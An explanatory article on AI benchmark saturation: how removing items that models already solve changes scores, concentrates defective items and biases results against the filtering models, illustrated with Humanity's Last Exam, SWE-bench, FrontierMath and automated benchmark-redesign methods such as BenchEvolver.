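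### Solving an item once, on average or every time

If a model's true success rate on an item is $p$, three different figures describe how it will do over $k$ attempts:

- pass@1 is simply $p$;
- pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is $1-(1-p)^k$;
- pass^k, the chance of success on every attempt, is $p^k$.

If a model solves an item with probability $p = 0.69$ on each of four independent attempts, it has a 69% chance of solving it on any one attempt, a 99% chance of solving it at least once, and a 23% chance of solving it every time. The same item can therefore look almost certain to be solved or unlikely to be, depending on which measure the designer uses.

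In 2025, the research group Epoch AI sorted high-school competition problems by difficulty. On the four hardest problems from the AIME, an American mathematics exam, GPT-5 had four attempts at each and succeeded in 11 of the 16 (69%). It solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI concluded that the remaining gap came from a lack of reliability rather than a lack of capability. Dropping every problem GPT-5 had solved at least once would have removed all four, while dropping only those it solved on every attempt would have removed at most two, because solving three every time would take 12 successes.

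Four problems is a tiny sample, so Epoch AI also looked at the harder half of HMMT, a student-run competition. GPT-5 scored 78% on those 15 problems and solved all but one at least once.

A model's results on individual items can change between runs even when its total score does not. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 research-level mathematics problems twice and solved six each time. It solved only four of the problems both times, so the two runs together solved eight. One run used the ordinary web app and the other used Epoch AI's own testing software, which may explain part of the difference.

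These scores are now badly out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model scored 98% on the same benchmark. But models are still inconsistent on other tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about scientific images, attempting each of 161 tasks three times. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra on 101. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent.

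A sensible removal rule matches the score that the benchmark reports. Artificial Analysis ranks models on its data-analysis benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, by pass^5 (success on all five attempts), reasoning that an analyst's answers are only useful if they hold up without re-checking. If two models solve an item 99% and 95% of the time, their pass^5 rates are 95% and 77%. The item is close to useless for separating them by pass@1, but it can still be worth keeping if the benchmark reports pass^5.

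### What different removal rules do

The next table gives the chance that each of four rules removes an item when the panel has three models. The single-attempt rule uses three attempts in total, and the others use up to 15. The average rule pools all 15 attempts, so it allows one failure.

| True success rates | One attempt each, all succeed | Five each, all succeed | Five each, average of at least 90% | Five each, every model succeeds at least once |
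|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 98%, 98%, 98% | 94% | 74% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100%, 100%, 80% | 80% | 33% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 100%, 90%, 60% | 54% | 5% | 22% | 99% |

The last rule hardly distinguishes between these items, and it can empty a benchmark quickly. Of the 54 original CritPt challenges kept in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, GPT-5.6 Sol alone solved 94.4% at least once in four attempts. Dropping those would have left three challenges.

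With averaging, one stray failure doesn't keep an otherwise solved item in the benchmark, but good results from most models can hide poor results from one. With seven models and five attempts each, a 90% average allows three failures, which could all come from the same model. With ten models, one could fail all five of its attempts. A designer could instead require each model to reach 90%, but with five attempts a model would have to succeed on all of them, so this change only helps with ten or more attempts per model.

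Requiring success on every attempt protects against this, but the standard gets stricter as the number of attempts grows. If each of the three models succeeds on 98% of attempts, the rule removes the item with probability 94% after one attempt each, 74% after five and 30% after twenty. Two benchmarks that both drop items "solved on every attempt" may therefore apply quite different standards.

A cleaner approach is to choose an acceptable failure rate first and calculate the number of attempts from it. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 attempts with no failures, or 93 with at most one. Testing seven models 59 times each takes 413 attempts. Artificial Analysis reports average costs of $0.96 to $13.04 per task for the ten leading models in its October index. At those prices, 413 attempts would cost roughly $400 to $5,400 per item, which is probably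 more than most designers would pay to justify a deletion.

The strict rule takes far fewer attempts if the designer stops early. One failure is enough to keep an item, so the designer can start with the model most likely to fail and stop as soon as it does. On the item with success rates of 100%, 90% and 60%, the weakest model would make 2.3 attempts on average before failing or completing all five, and 92% of the time it would fail and the item would be kept. The shortened runs can't also be used to score that model, because they are designed to end on a failure.

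For a small benchmark, wrongly keeping an item usually does less harm than wrongly removing one. The extra item uses some computing time, and it can still be removed after later results. Wrongly removing an item takes evidence about reliability out of the score, and nobody will notice the mistake unless someone runs the item again.

### The choice of panel

Under any rule that requires every model to succeed, adding a model to the panel can shrink the set of removed items but never enlarge it. A weak model can block nearly all removals, so a designer who wants to compare strong models needs a strong panel. But a panel drawn from a single developer can remove too many items. Suppose one developer's models reliably solve 70 of 100 items, another's solve a different 70, and 55 items are common to both. A panel from the first developer alone removes 70 items, including 15 that the second developer's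 models don't reliably solve, while a panel with models from both removes only the 55. Success by seven closely related models is therefore weaker grounds for removing an item than success by seven models from different developers.

Other people can judge such choices only if the designer publishes them. The CritPt rule specifies the number of models, the number of attempts and the required result. Artificial Analysis dropped "saturated" questions from AA-Omniscience, but its methodology gives no threshold for saturation.

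### Items with partial credit

For an item with several targets, such as the program with five planted bugs, the designer also has to decide what counts as solving it. ITBench-AA, in which models look for the root causes of failures in computer systems, uses precision at full recall, a stricter score than full recall alone. An attempt that misses any root cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its reported causes that are correct.

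A model that reports exactly the five bugs scores 1, one that also reports five false alarms scores 0.5, and one that reports only four of the bugs scores 0. The first two models both have full recall, so a removal rule based on recall alone could drop an item on which their scores differ by half a point. If a benchmark gives graded scores, an item should count as unanimously solved only when every attempt earns full marks.

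Long checklists cause the opposite problem. In Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, each task has between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. If a model meets each of 55 criteria 99% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in only 58% of attempts. Seven such models with five attempts each would almost never produce 35 perfect results. A rule that requires perfect results would keep the task indefinitely, even though every model would score close to the maximum with partial credit.

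Artificial Analysis also reports near-pass rates for this benchmark, which allow one or two missed criteria. For the same model, these would be 89% and 98%, ignoring the benchmark's separate penalty for made-up facts. A designer could remove tasks based on one of these rates, or drop individual criteria instead of whole tasks. Dropping a criterion that every model always meets saves some grading and doesn't change the panel's all-criteria pass rates, but it lowers the partial-credit score of any attempt that missed another criterion.

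## What happens to the items that remain after filtering?

Removing solved items makes a benchmark look harder, partly for reasons unrelated to the real difficulty of its items. Defective items are more likely to remain than sound ones, and some sound items remain only because a model happened to get them wrong. The models used for filtering may also score worse on the remaining items than equally good models that weren't used.

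### Defective items become a larger share

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items (5%) are defective. Models solve 90% of the sound items but only 2% of the defective ones, because the grader usually rejects correct answers to them. If the designer drops every solved item, 95 sound items and 49 defective ones remain. The defective share rises from 5% to 34%, and a model that solves every sound problem would score about 66%.

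More generally, let $r$ be the defective share before filtering, $p$ the share of sound items that the filter removes, and $q$ the share of defective items that it removes. The defective share afterwards is

$$\frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q)+(1-r)(1-p)}$$

The table keeps $r$ at 5% and $q$ at 2%.

| Sound items removed | Sound items left | Defective items left | Defective share | Score of a model that solves every sound item |
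|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 570 | 49 | 8% | 92% |
| 70% | 285 | 49 | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34% | 66% |
| 99% | about 10 | 49 | 84% | 16% |

The effect is mild if the filter removes only a minority of the sound items, which is common when designers drop only the items that every model solves. It is severe if models already solve nearly all the sound items. The last few items that models fail on a nearly saturated benchmark therefore deserve the most suspicion.

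Filtering does remove items whose defects make them too easy. If a coding task's tests accept incomplete work, most models will pass, and the filter will remove the task along with the sound items those models solved.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The filter described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was much stricter than one that removes only the questions every model solves. Contributors' questions first went to a panel of models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports that 3,000 of these made the first public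 release. The exam now has 2,500 questions.

A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model's correct answer won't match the key. The human reviewers could miss such errors, since they didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Later audits found many errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse compared biology and chemistry answers with the published literature and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. In their own checks, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single expert's dissent counts as a dispute, so much of the gap between the two audits may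 come from how they counted disagreement. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.

These audits can't show how many of the errors are due to the filter, because they didn't cover the questions it rejected. But a small share of bad submissions would be enough to produce this error rate. If 18% of the 13,000 surviving questions were defective, that would be 2,340 questions, or 3.3% of the 70,000 attempts. This calculation is rough, because contributors could try several versions of a question and reviewers removed some of the bad ones.

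*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to repair the whole exam. Experts checked each question and answer, with help from several models that each attempted the question eight times. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and a third group chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 (28%) stayed in a separate set because the experts couldn't establish whether they were valid.

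The 1,143 revisions fixed formatting errors and flaws in the worked explanations as well as wrong answers, so the total doesn't show how many answers were wrong. The scores give a better idea of how many errors mattered. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam. The true share could be lower, because the models' answers helped direct the repairs, and experts were more likely to notice a wrong answer key if the models disagreed with it.

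### Defects in other benchmarks

The vision-language benchmark MMGist is a second example of filtering against models. Yuan and colleagues first removed 9,465 items that models could often answer without seeing the image. They then ran 12 models eight times on each remaining item and removed those with average accuracy above 90%, which left 8,831. Finally, they used simple statistical rules, a panel of five models and human experts to look for defects in these items, and removed another 1,569 (18%).

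The evidence from coding benchmarks is different because nobody had filtered those sets against models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real software and pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the 138 were defective. In 49 of them, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct program that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

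Even if the other 362 tasks had no defects, 16% of the whole benchmark would be defective. Among the tasks that o3 struggled with, 59% were defective, so dropping the tasks that o3 solved every time would have left a set in which most tasks were defective.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated check of the instructions, tests and model attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks. In one broken task, the prompt showed a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two.

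Very hard mathematics problems can also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The page describes vetting by mathematicians but no filtering against models, so these errors aren't evidence of what such filtering does.

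The next table compares the results. Its last row comes from Land and Bikel, who checked by hand the 27 items that every generative model in their study failed.

| Items | Filtered against models? | Items covered | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMGist, after the 90% filter | Yes | 8,831 | 1,569 (18%) |
| MMGist's original pool, items no model solved | No | 695 | about 193 (28%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks o3 didn't solve consistently | No | 138 | 82 (59%) |
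| SWE-Bench Pro, all public tasks | No | 731 | 200 to 249 (27% to 34%) |
| FrontierMath, first version | None described | 350 | 147 (42%) |
| Land and Bikel's benchmarks, items every generative model failed | No | 27 | 27 (100%) |

Of the 27 items in the last row, 22 have wrong labels and five have no single defensible answer. Most of these benchmarks are easy for strong models, so the models should very rarely all fail a sound item. By contrast, MMGist's original pool included some extremely hard visual puzzles, and 72% of the items that no model solved had no confirmed defect. An item that every model fails is therefore a good candidate for review, but it is less likely to be defective when the benchmark's sound items are hard.

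Defects also affect some models more than others. Epoch AI fixed two faulty problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. One had a faulty grader, and regrading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other had an error in its statement. When Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%, only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

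Each of the 48 private problems is worth about two points, so the two repairs could raise a score by up to four. That is a lot on a test where GPT-5 Pro had solved only six problems per run. Weaker models gained nothing, because they couldn't solve the corrected problems either. A defect in a very hard item mostly lowers the scores of the few models able to solve it.

### Scores rise when the filter models try again

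Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items and never solves the other 100. The designer runs the model once and drops the items it solves, which removes about 50. The model's score on the remaining 150 is 0% by construction. But it still has a 50% chance of solving each of about 50 of those, so on a rerun it will solve about 25 and score about 17%, although neither the model nor the items have changed.

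Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The designer selected items partly for the model's bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. If the designer makes $k$ attempts and drops any item that the model solves at least once, the expected score on a rerun is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^k}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^k}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's true success rate on item $i$. For the same 200 items this is 17% after one attempt, 10% after two and 3% after four. More attempts reduce the rebound because fewer of the solvable items survive.

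GPT-4o later scored about 3% on Humanity's Last Exam and o1 about 8%, although both had helped to reject questions. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses. They kept the questions that models sometimes solve, and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. It would be especially misleading to compare a new model's first score with the 0% that the filter models scored on the exact-answer questions during selection.

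Scores rebound much less on a rerun when the designer drops only items that every model solves. Suppose a model solves each of 100 items 90% of the time, and the designer drops those it solves on all five attempts. About 41 items remain. The model averaged 76% on these originally and would average 90% on a rerun. If seven such models must all solve an item on all five attempts before the designer drops it, the designer will drop only two or three of the 100 items, and the models' scores on the rest will hardly change on a rerun.

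### The filter models can lose ground

Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given item, a filter could favour models outside the panel. For example, three equally good models might each solve 60 of 100 items. All three solve the same 38 items, each pair solves another seven that the third fails, each model solves eight that the other two fail, and no model solves the remaining 17.

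| Items dropped | Items left | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those that A and B both solve | 55 | 27% | 27% | 40% |
| Those that A or B solves | 25 | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Those that all three solve | 62 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If the filter uses only A and B and removes the items that both solve, each loses 45 of its successes, while C loses only the 38 that it also solves. C then scores 13 points higher than A and B, although all three models are equally good. The gap is even larger if the designer rejects every item that either A or B solves, which is close to the rule for exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Adding C to the filter makes the three scores equal again.

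The size of this bias depends on how much overlap there is in the items the models solve. If C had solved every item that both A and B solved, dropping those items would have left all three with the same score. Strong models tend to solve the same items, so the bias from a unanimous filter is probably smaller in practice than in this example. It could still matter when the leading models are only a few points apart.

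Researchers were already using adversarial filtering to build harder language benchmarks in 2019. This method selects test examples by how difficult they are for a model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two examples from that year, one by Sakaguchi and colleagues and one by Nie and colleagues.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the fairness of such sets using 18 models as filters. Stronger filter models produced harder test sets, but the models' ranking depended heavily on which one had done the filtering. Filtering also selected a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so it concentrated doubtful labels. The models were far weaker than current ones, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their strength.

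MMGist allows a rough check, with newer models, of whether filtering penalizes the models used to do it. Yuan and colleagues used five models to identify items answerable without the image, and all five also appear in the final ranking of 27. Between the original pool and the final set, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places and GPT-5-Mini fell two. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept its place, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose one and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two. The five models show no consistent penalty, perhaps because the filter used their average accuracy, so no single model could remove an item by solving it. The later filtering stages also affected the ranks, so this isn't a clean test.

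A less strict filter can limit the bias. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics questions that contributors tested on five models. A question could go forward if at most three of the five answered it correctly, so these models can still get many of the accepted questions right. When some of them solve a question, their answers are also evidence that the answer key is right. The guidelines rule out questions that models fail only because of a trivial misreading, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number.

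### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy for the rebound is to run the filter models again and publish the new scores, using the old ones only to select items. But a rerun doesn't fix defective items, because a faulty grader will reject a correct answer again. It also doesn't remove the bias against the panel. In the example with three models, A and B would still score 27% and C 40%.

A designer who has scores on the full benchmark can use models from outside the panel to detect that bias. If a panel model and an outside model scored similarly before filtering but very differently afterwards, the filter is a likely reason. When an outside model independently reaches an item's expected answer, that is also evidence that the answer key is correct and the item is sound.

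That evidence is weaker if a model may have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Land and Bikel found a similar pattern in a reward model, a system that scores other models' answers. On tests of preference between answers, it agreed with 78% of the labels that their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been exposed to the benchmark data or tuned too much towards the benchmark. After filtering, defective items make up a larger share of the score, so a model that has memorised wrong answers gains a larger advantage.

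Statistical checks can find suspicious items in a large benchmark without anyone reading all of it. Truong and colleagues adapt classical item analysis for this purpose. If one total score is a reasonable summary of a model's ability, an item's results should correlate positively with the total and with the results on other items. Human experts review items that break this pattern. They checked 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks, and in the benchmark with the highest rate of confirmed faults, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. In one case, the grader for GSM8K rejected "$7.00" because the answer key listed "7".

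Repairing such faults can change a ranking considerably. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K in which about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third-lowest before the revision and second-highest after it.

Land and Bikel's method flags items on which stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give answers that differ from the answer key. It fits two curves to each item's results. In one, the chance of matching the key approaches 100% as ability rises, and in the other it approaches zero. If the second curve fits better, the label may be wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled after reading other models' arguments. These judgments are less reliable than a full expert review, although Land and Bikel also inspected many of the flagged items by hand.

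Neither method suits a designer with only a small panel of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 29, precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 90%. With seven models it was 71%, slightly worse than the 75% from counting how many models disagreed with the answer key.

Very hard items can also be falsely flagged as having wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose keys they assumed to be correct because experts had written and checked them. Weaker models seemed to be guessing on these six questions, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. The results alone can't distinguish this pattern from one caused by a wrong key.

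A more basic problem is that neither method can assess an item that every model fails, because the results for that item don't vary. The designer should therefore run these checks on the full benchmark, using weak models as well as strong ones, before dropping anything, and send the items that every model fails to human reviewers.

The concentration of defects helps those reviewers. In the example at the start of this section, they would find 49 of the 50 defective items by checking only the 144 that models didn't solve. But the review has to be thorough. Three experts examined each candidate for SWE-bench Verified before it entered the benchmark, and at least 16% of the accepted tasks were still defective. When repairing Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle 28% of the questions even with several rounds of review.

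Reviewing only the failures also misses items with inadequate tests, which models can pass with incomplete work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the solved items before the designer drops them.

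## How is each new round of a benchmark made harder?

Dropping solved items lowers the average score but doesn't add harder ones. The designer has to write those, which usually takes several rounds.

### The redesign loop

Suppose newer models find all five planted bugs in the earlier example program on every attempt. The designer reads their solutions and notices that each bug was visible on a single line, so no model had to work out how the parts of the program fit together. If other items already cover this kind of bug, the designer can drop the program. Otherwise, they can rewrite it so that reading line by line is no longer enough, or replace it with a harder program that tests the same skill.

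Before the panel attempts the new version, someone who doesn't know the answer should try to solve it from the statement alone. The designer should also check that the grader accepts every correct answer. Without these checks, a broken item can be mistaken for a hard one, because the two look the same in the results. The panel then makes fresh attempts, and any item that every model still solves goes through another round.

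### Real and false difficulty

Real difficulty comes from the task itself, for example from extra steps, rarer knowledge or a longer piece of work, while vague wording, hidden requirements and unfair grading create false difficulty. The table shows some ways to make the bug-finding item harder.

| Change to the item | Why models may now fail | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A bug appears only when two functions run in a certain order | They have to follow the program's state across functions | Real |
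| A bug depends on a rarely used rule of the programming language | They may not know the rule | Real |
| The program grows from 50 lines to 5,000 | They have to search and remember much more code | Real |
| The statement no longer explains what one function should do | They can't tell a bug from a design choice | False |
| The grader accepts only one of two lines where a bug could be fixed | They lose credit for a correct report | False |

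One way to test whether an item is actually hard is to clarify its statement without giving away any of the solution, then run the models again. If they now succeed, most of the difficulty came from the unclear wording.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far rewriting can lower scores when the underlying problem stays the same. It uses 12 families of programming problems, each with an easy and a hard version. For example, a computer can quickly check whether two colours are enough for a network's points so that no linked points match, but nobody knows a fast general method for three colours.

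One model repeatedly rewrote each problem to make a panel of four other models fail. It could change the story, state limits indirectly or add constraints that didn't affect the answer. A trusted solver had to reproduce every example in the new statement, and a model outside the panel had to solve the rewritten problem.

The rewriting lowered accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on the easy versions and 19.5 on the hard ones. This narrowed the gap between them from 24.6 points to 14.5, so the rewritten problems showed the effect of computational difficulty less clearly. Whether this counts as false difficulty depends on what the benchmark is for. Recognising a familiar problem inside a long story (the statements averaged 378 words) is a useful skill, but a benchmark meant to test algorithm design would now partly measure reading.

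Some failures had little to do with either skill. Runtime errors made up 44.1% of failures on the hard versions, and malformed or truncated code caused nearly half of those errors, or about a fifth of all failures.

The automated checks also missed some bad rewrites. Human annotators found that 20 of 480 sampled statements (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but at the same rate roughly 70 more would remain among the statements the annotators didn't check.

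### When to stop

An average pass rate between 25% and 50% for the strongest current models seems a reasonable target, with the lower end better for a benchmark that has to last. A designer shouldn't aim for zero, because items that very few models solve separate few pairs of models. An item that a quarter of the panel solves separates 75% as many pairs as one that half of the panel solves, but an item that 5% of the panel solves separates only 19% as many.

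The reasons for new failures matter as much as the score, so reviewers can examine a sample of the items that models have just started to fail after each round. If most of these failures come from the wording or the grader, another round will mainly add defects, and the designer should repair the existing items instead.

### Three earlier sequences

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) is an early benchmark built in rounds. It tests natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another. People wrote examples that exposed a model's weaknesses, and the researchers set some aside as a test set and trained a new model. They repeated the process against the stronger model, producing three rounds of increasing difficulty. The benchmark now seems to play little part in comparing leading models. Artificial Analysis lists nearly 40 current and retired evaluations, but not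 this one or the two BIG-Bench successors described next.

BIG-Bench is a large collection of language tasks contributed by many research teams. To create BIG-Bench Hard, its designers filtered whole tasks instead of single questions and compared models with people rather than with each other. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they kept 23 tasks on which no model had outperformed the average human rater.

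*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) then replaced each of these tasks with a harder one testing the same reasoning skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored much lower on almost all the new tasks. The main exception was a task about what a pronoun refers to. On the old version, the model often answered that the pronoun was ambiguous, sometimes with good reason. In "Alex told us that they could not meet", "they" could mean Alex or a group. In several cases the model chose the expected answer once the instructions restricted "ambiguous" to pronouns whose meaning the context couldn't settle. The old task was therefore hard partly because of ambiguous sentences and unclear instructions, which probably explains why the model didn't score much lower on the new version.

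BIG-Bench Extra Hard was still very difficult for small models in early 2026. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model with about 7 billion parameters scored 14.29% after extra training on reasoning problems. The standard version scored lower than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

The third sequence runs from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. They require more reasoning and have ten answer options instead of four. The extra options lower scores even if the questions are no harder. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Like MMLU, MMLU-Pro has also been retired. Artificial Analysis removed it from its Intelligence Index in January 2026 and no longer reports scores on it.

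### Index v5 and AA-Omniscience v1.1

That January update, version 4.0 of the index, also removed the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME problems. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale, compared with 73 on the old one. By October the index needed another overhaul, and Artificial Analysis released version 5.

| Change in version 5 | Evaluations |
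|---|---|
| Removed | GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) |
| Replaced with a new version | Humanity's Last Exam with the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond; CritPt with the hard part of CritPt v2; AA-Omniscience with version 1.1 |
| Added | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) |
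| Kept | AA-Briefcase (long business projects), AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps), GDP.pdf (questions on long documents), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work on a command line) |

According to Artificial Analysis's version history, all nine evaluations, including the four that stayed, joined the index in their present versions in September or October 2026. The best model on version 5, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 at launch.

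Besides raising difficulty, the overhaul aimed to make it harder for models to learn the answers in training. Evaluations with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis didn't explain the three outright removals in its announcement, so they weren't necessarily due to saturation.

The new tests also widened the measured gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 points on version 5. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters or plans to. Because the two gaps come from different sets of tests, the change doesn't show that these models lost ground over time, although Artificial Analysis describes it as open models falling further behind.

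The effect of removing solved items can be hard to work out, as it is for the AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and a model loses no points for declining to answer.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out the 600 that Artificial Analysis had published. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was 0.6, so a few models' scores must have fallen much more.

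Artificial Analysis' evaluation page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the lower scores to the removal of saturated questions and adds that they don't mean the models got worse. The second point is right, but the first is uncertain because Artificial Analysis made other changes at the same time. It removed the published questions, which would also lower scores if models had learned the answers. It also repaired faulty questions, which would tend to raise scores, and added new ones, which could raise or lower them.

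The fall is also smaller than removing many solved questions would cause. Suppose a model answers 60% of the original questions correctly and 25% wrongly, for a score of 35. If the designer removes 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly, its score falls to 22. Removing only about 180 such questions would lower the score by 2 points. So either few questions were saturated, or other changes offset most of the effect, or many of the weaker models in the average couldn't answer the removed questions. Artificial Analysis could find out which by rescoring each model's old answers after each change separately.

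### Evolving the solution first

Some researchers have automated the repeated redesign of benchmarks. A model asked to write a harder problem may write a vague one, or one whose answer it gets wrong. For competitive programming, *BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these failures by changing the solution first and writing the problem afterwards.

1. A model takes the working solution to a problem that the target models already solve, and changes it so that the old approach is no longer enough.
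2. It writes a statement and tests to fit the new solution, and runs the solution to produce the expected outputs.
3. The system checks the example answers in three ways, using the new solution, a slow but simple program written from the statement alone, and a model that sees only the statement. If they disagree, it makes up to three repairs before giving up.
4. Two target models attempt the problem four times each. The system keeps the problem if it is harder than the original, at least as hard as the version it was built from, and not artificially difficult.
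5. The system records what worked and what failed, and uses an accepted problem as the starting point for the next round.

By default, the process stops after ten rounds, three accepted problems or four rejections in a row, or when a problem reaches the highest difficulty level.

Wu and colleagues give an example on their project page. The original problem asks how many lists of numbers have the same differences between neighbours as a given list, with every number inside its own limits. The first number determines all the others, so each number's limits allow a single range of starting values, and the solution is to find where the ranges overlap. The new version replaces differences with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The allowed starting values no longer form a single range, so the old method fails and a solver has to work through the bits. The target models solved the original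 in all eight attempts and the new version in four.

This difficulty is real, and the expert reviews suggest that it is typical. Six competitive programmers rated problems without knowing which were new. The average difficulty rating rose from 1.83 for the originals to 3.21 for the new problems on a five-point scale, and the clarity rating rose from 4.45 to 4.83. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the problems, the full method produced at least one accepted problem from 45 of 65 originals, and another model judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid. Writing the statement first produced accepted problems from only 29 originals, with 79.3% judged valid.

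Wu and colleagues then produced 55 new problems from 43 hard ones in LiveCodeBench. Average pass@1 across eight models fell 41.3 points, from 87.0% on the originals to 45.7% on the new problems. The new problems were kept partly because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed them, so some of those two models' drop could be due to chance failures during selection. But chance explains little of the result, since their scores fell by an average of 42.4 points and the other six models' scores fell by 40.9.

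The drop ranged from 15.8 points for Qwen 3.7 Max to 60.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen went from the lowest score on the originals to the second-highest on the new problems. Making a benchmark harder this way can therefore change which model ranks first, whereas removing items that all the models solve cannot.

For the final benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, human reviewers removed poor-quality problems, and the designers kept only new problems with an average pass rate between 5% and 75%. The lower limit guards against degenerate problems, and the upper limit removes problems that are too easy. Scores on the resulting 91 problems, including 27 difficult original problems, ranged from 27.5% to 62.6%.

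*MetaBench-Harness* (2026) automates more of the process by using two loops. One generates a new benchmark in each round, and the other improves the software that generates the benchmarks, based on how earlier rounds went.

### Tuning a benchmark to a target score

BenchEvolver looks for problems that are harder than the last ones, but it doesn't aim for a particular pass rate. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does, called BeTaL. It needs a program that can generate problems and their answers from a list of settings. One of the paper's examples asks where objects end up after a series of moves on a board, with settings for the board's size and the number and type of moves.

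The user chooses a target, such as a 50% pass rate for a certain model. A second model, the designer, proposes settings, and the program generates a small set of problems from them. The first model attempts the problems, and the designer adjusts the settings based on the result. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that came closest to the target and generates a larger benchmark from them.

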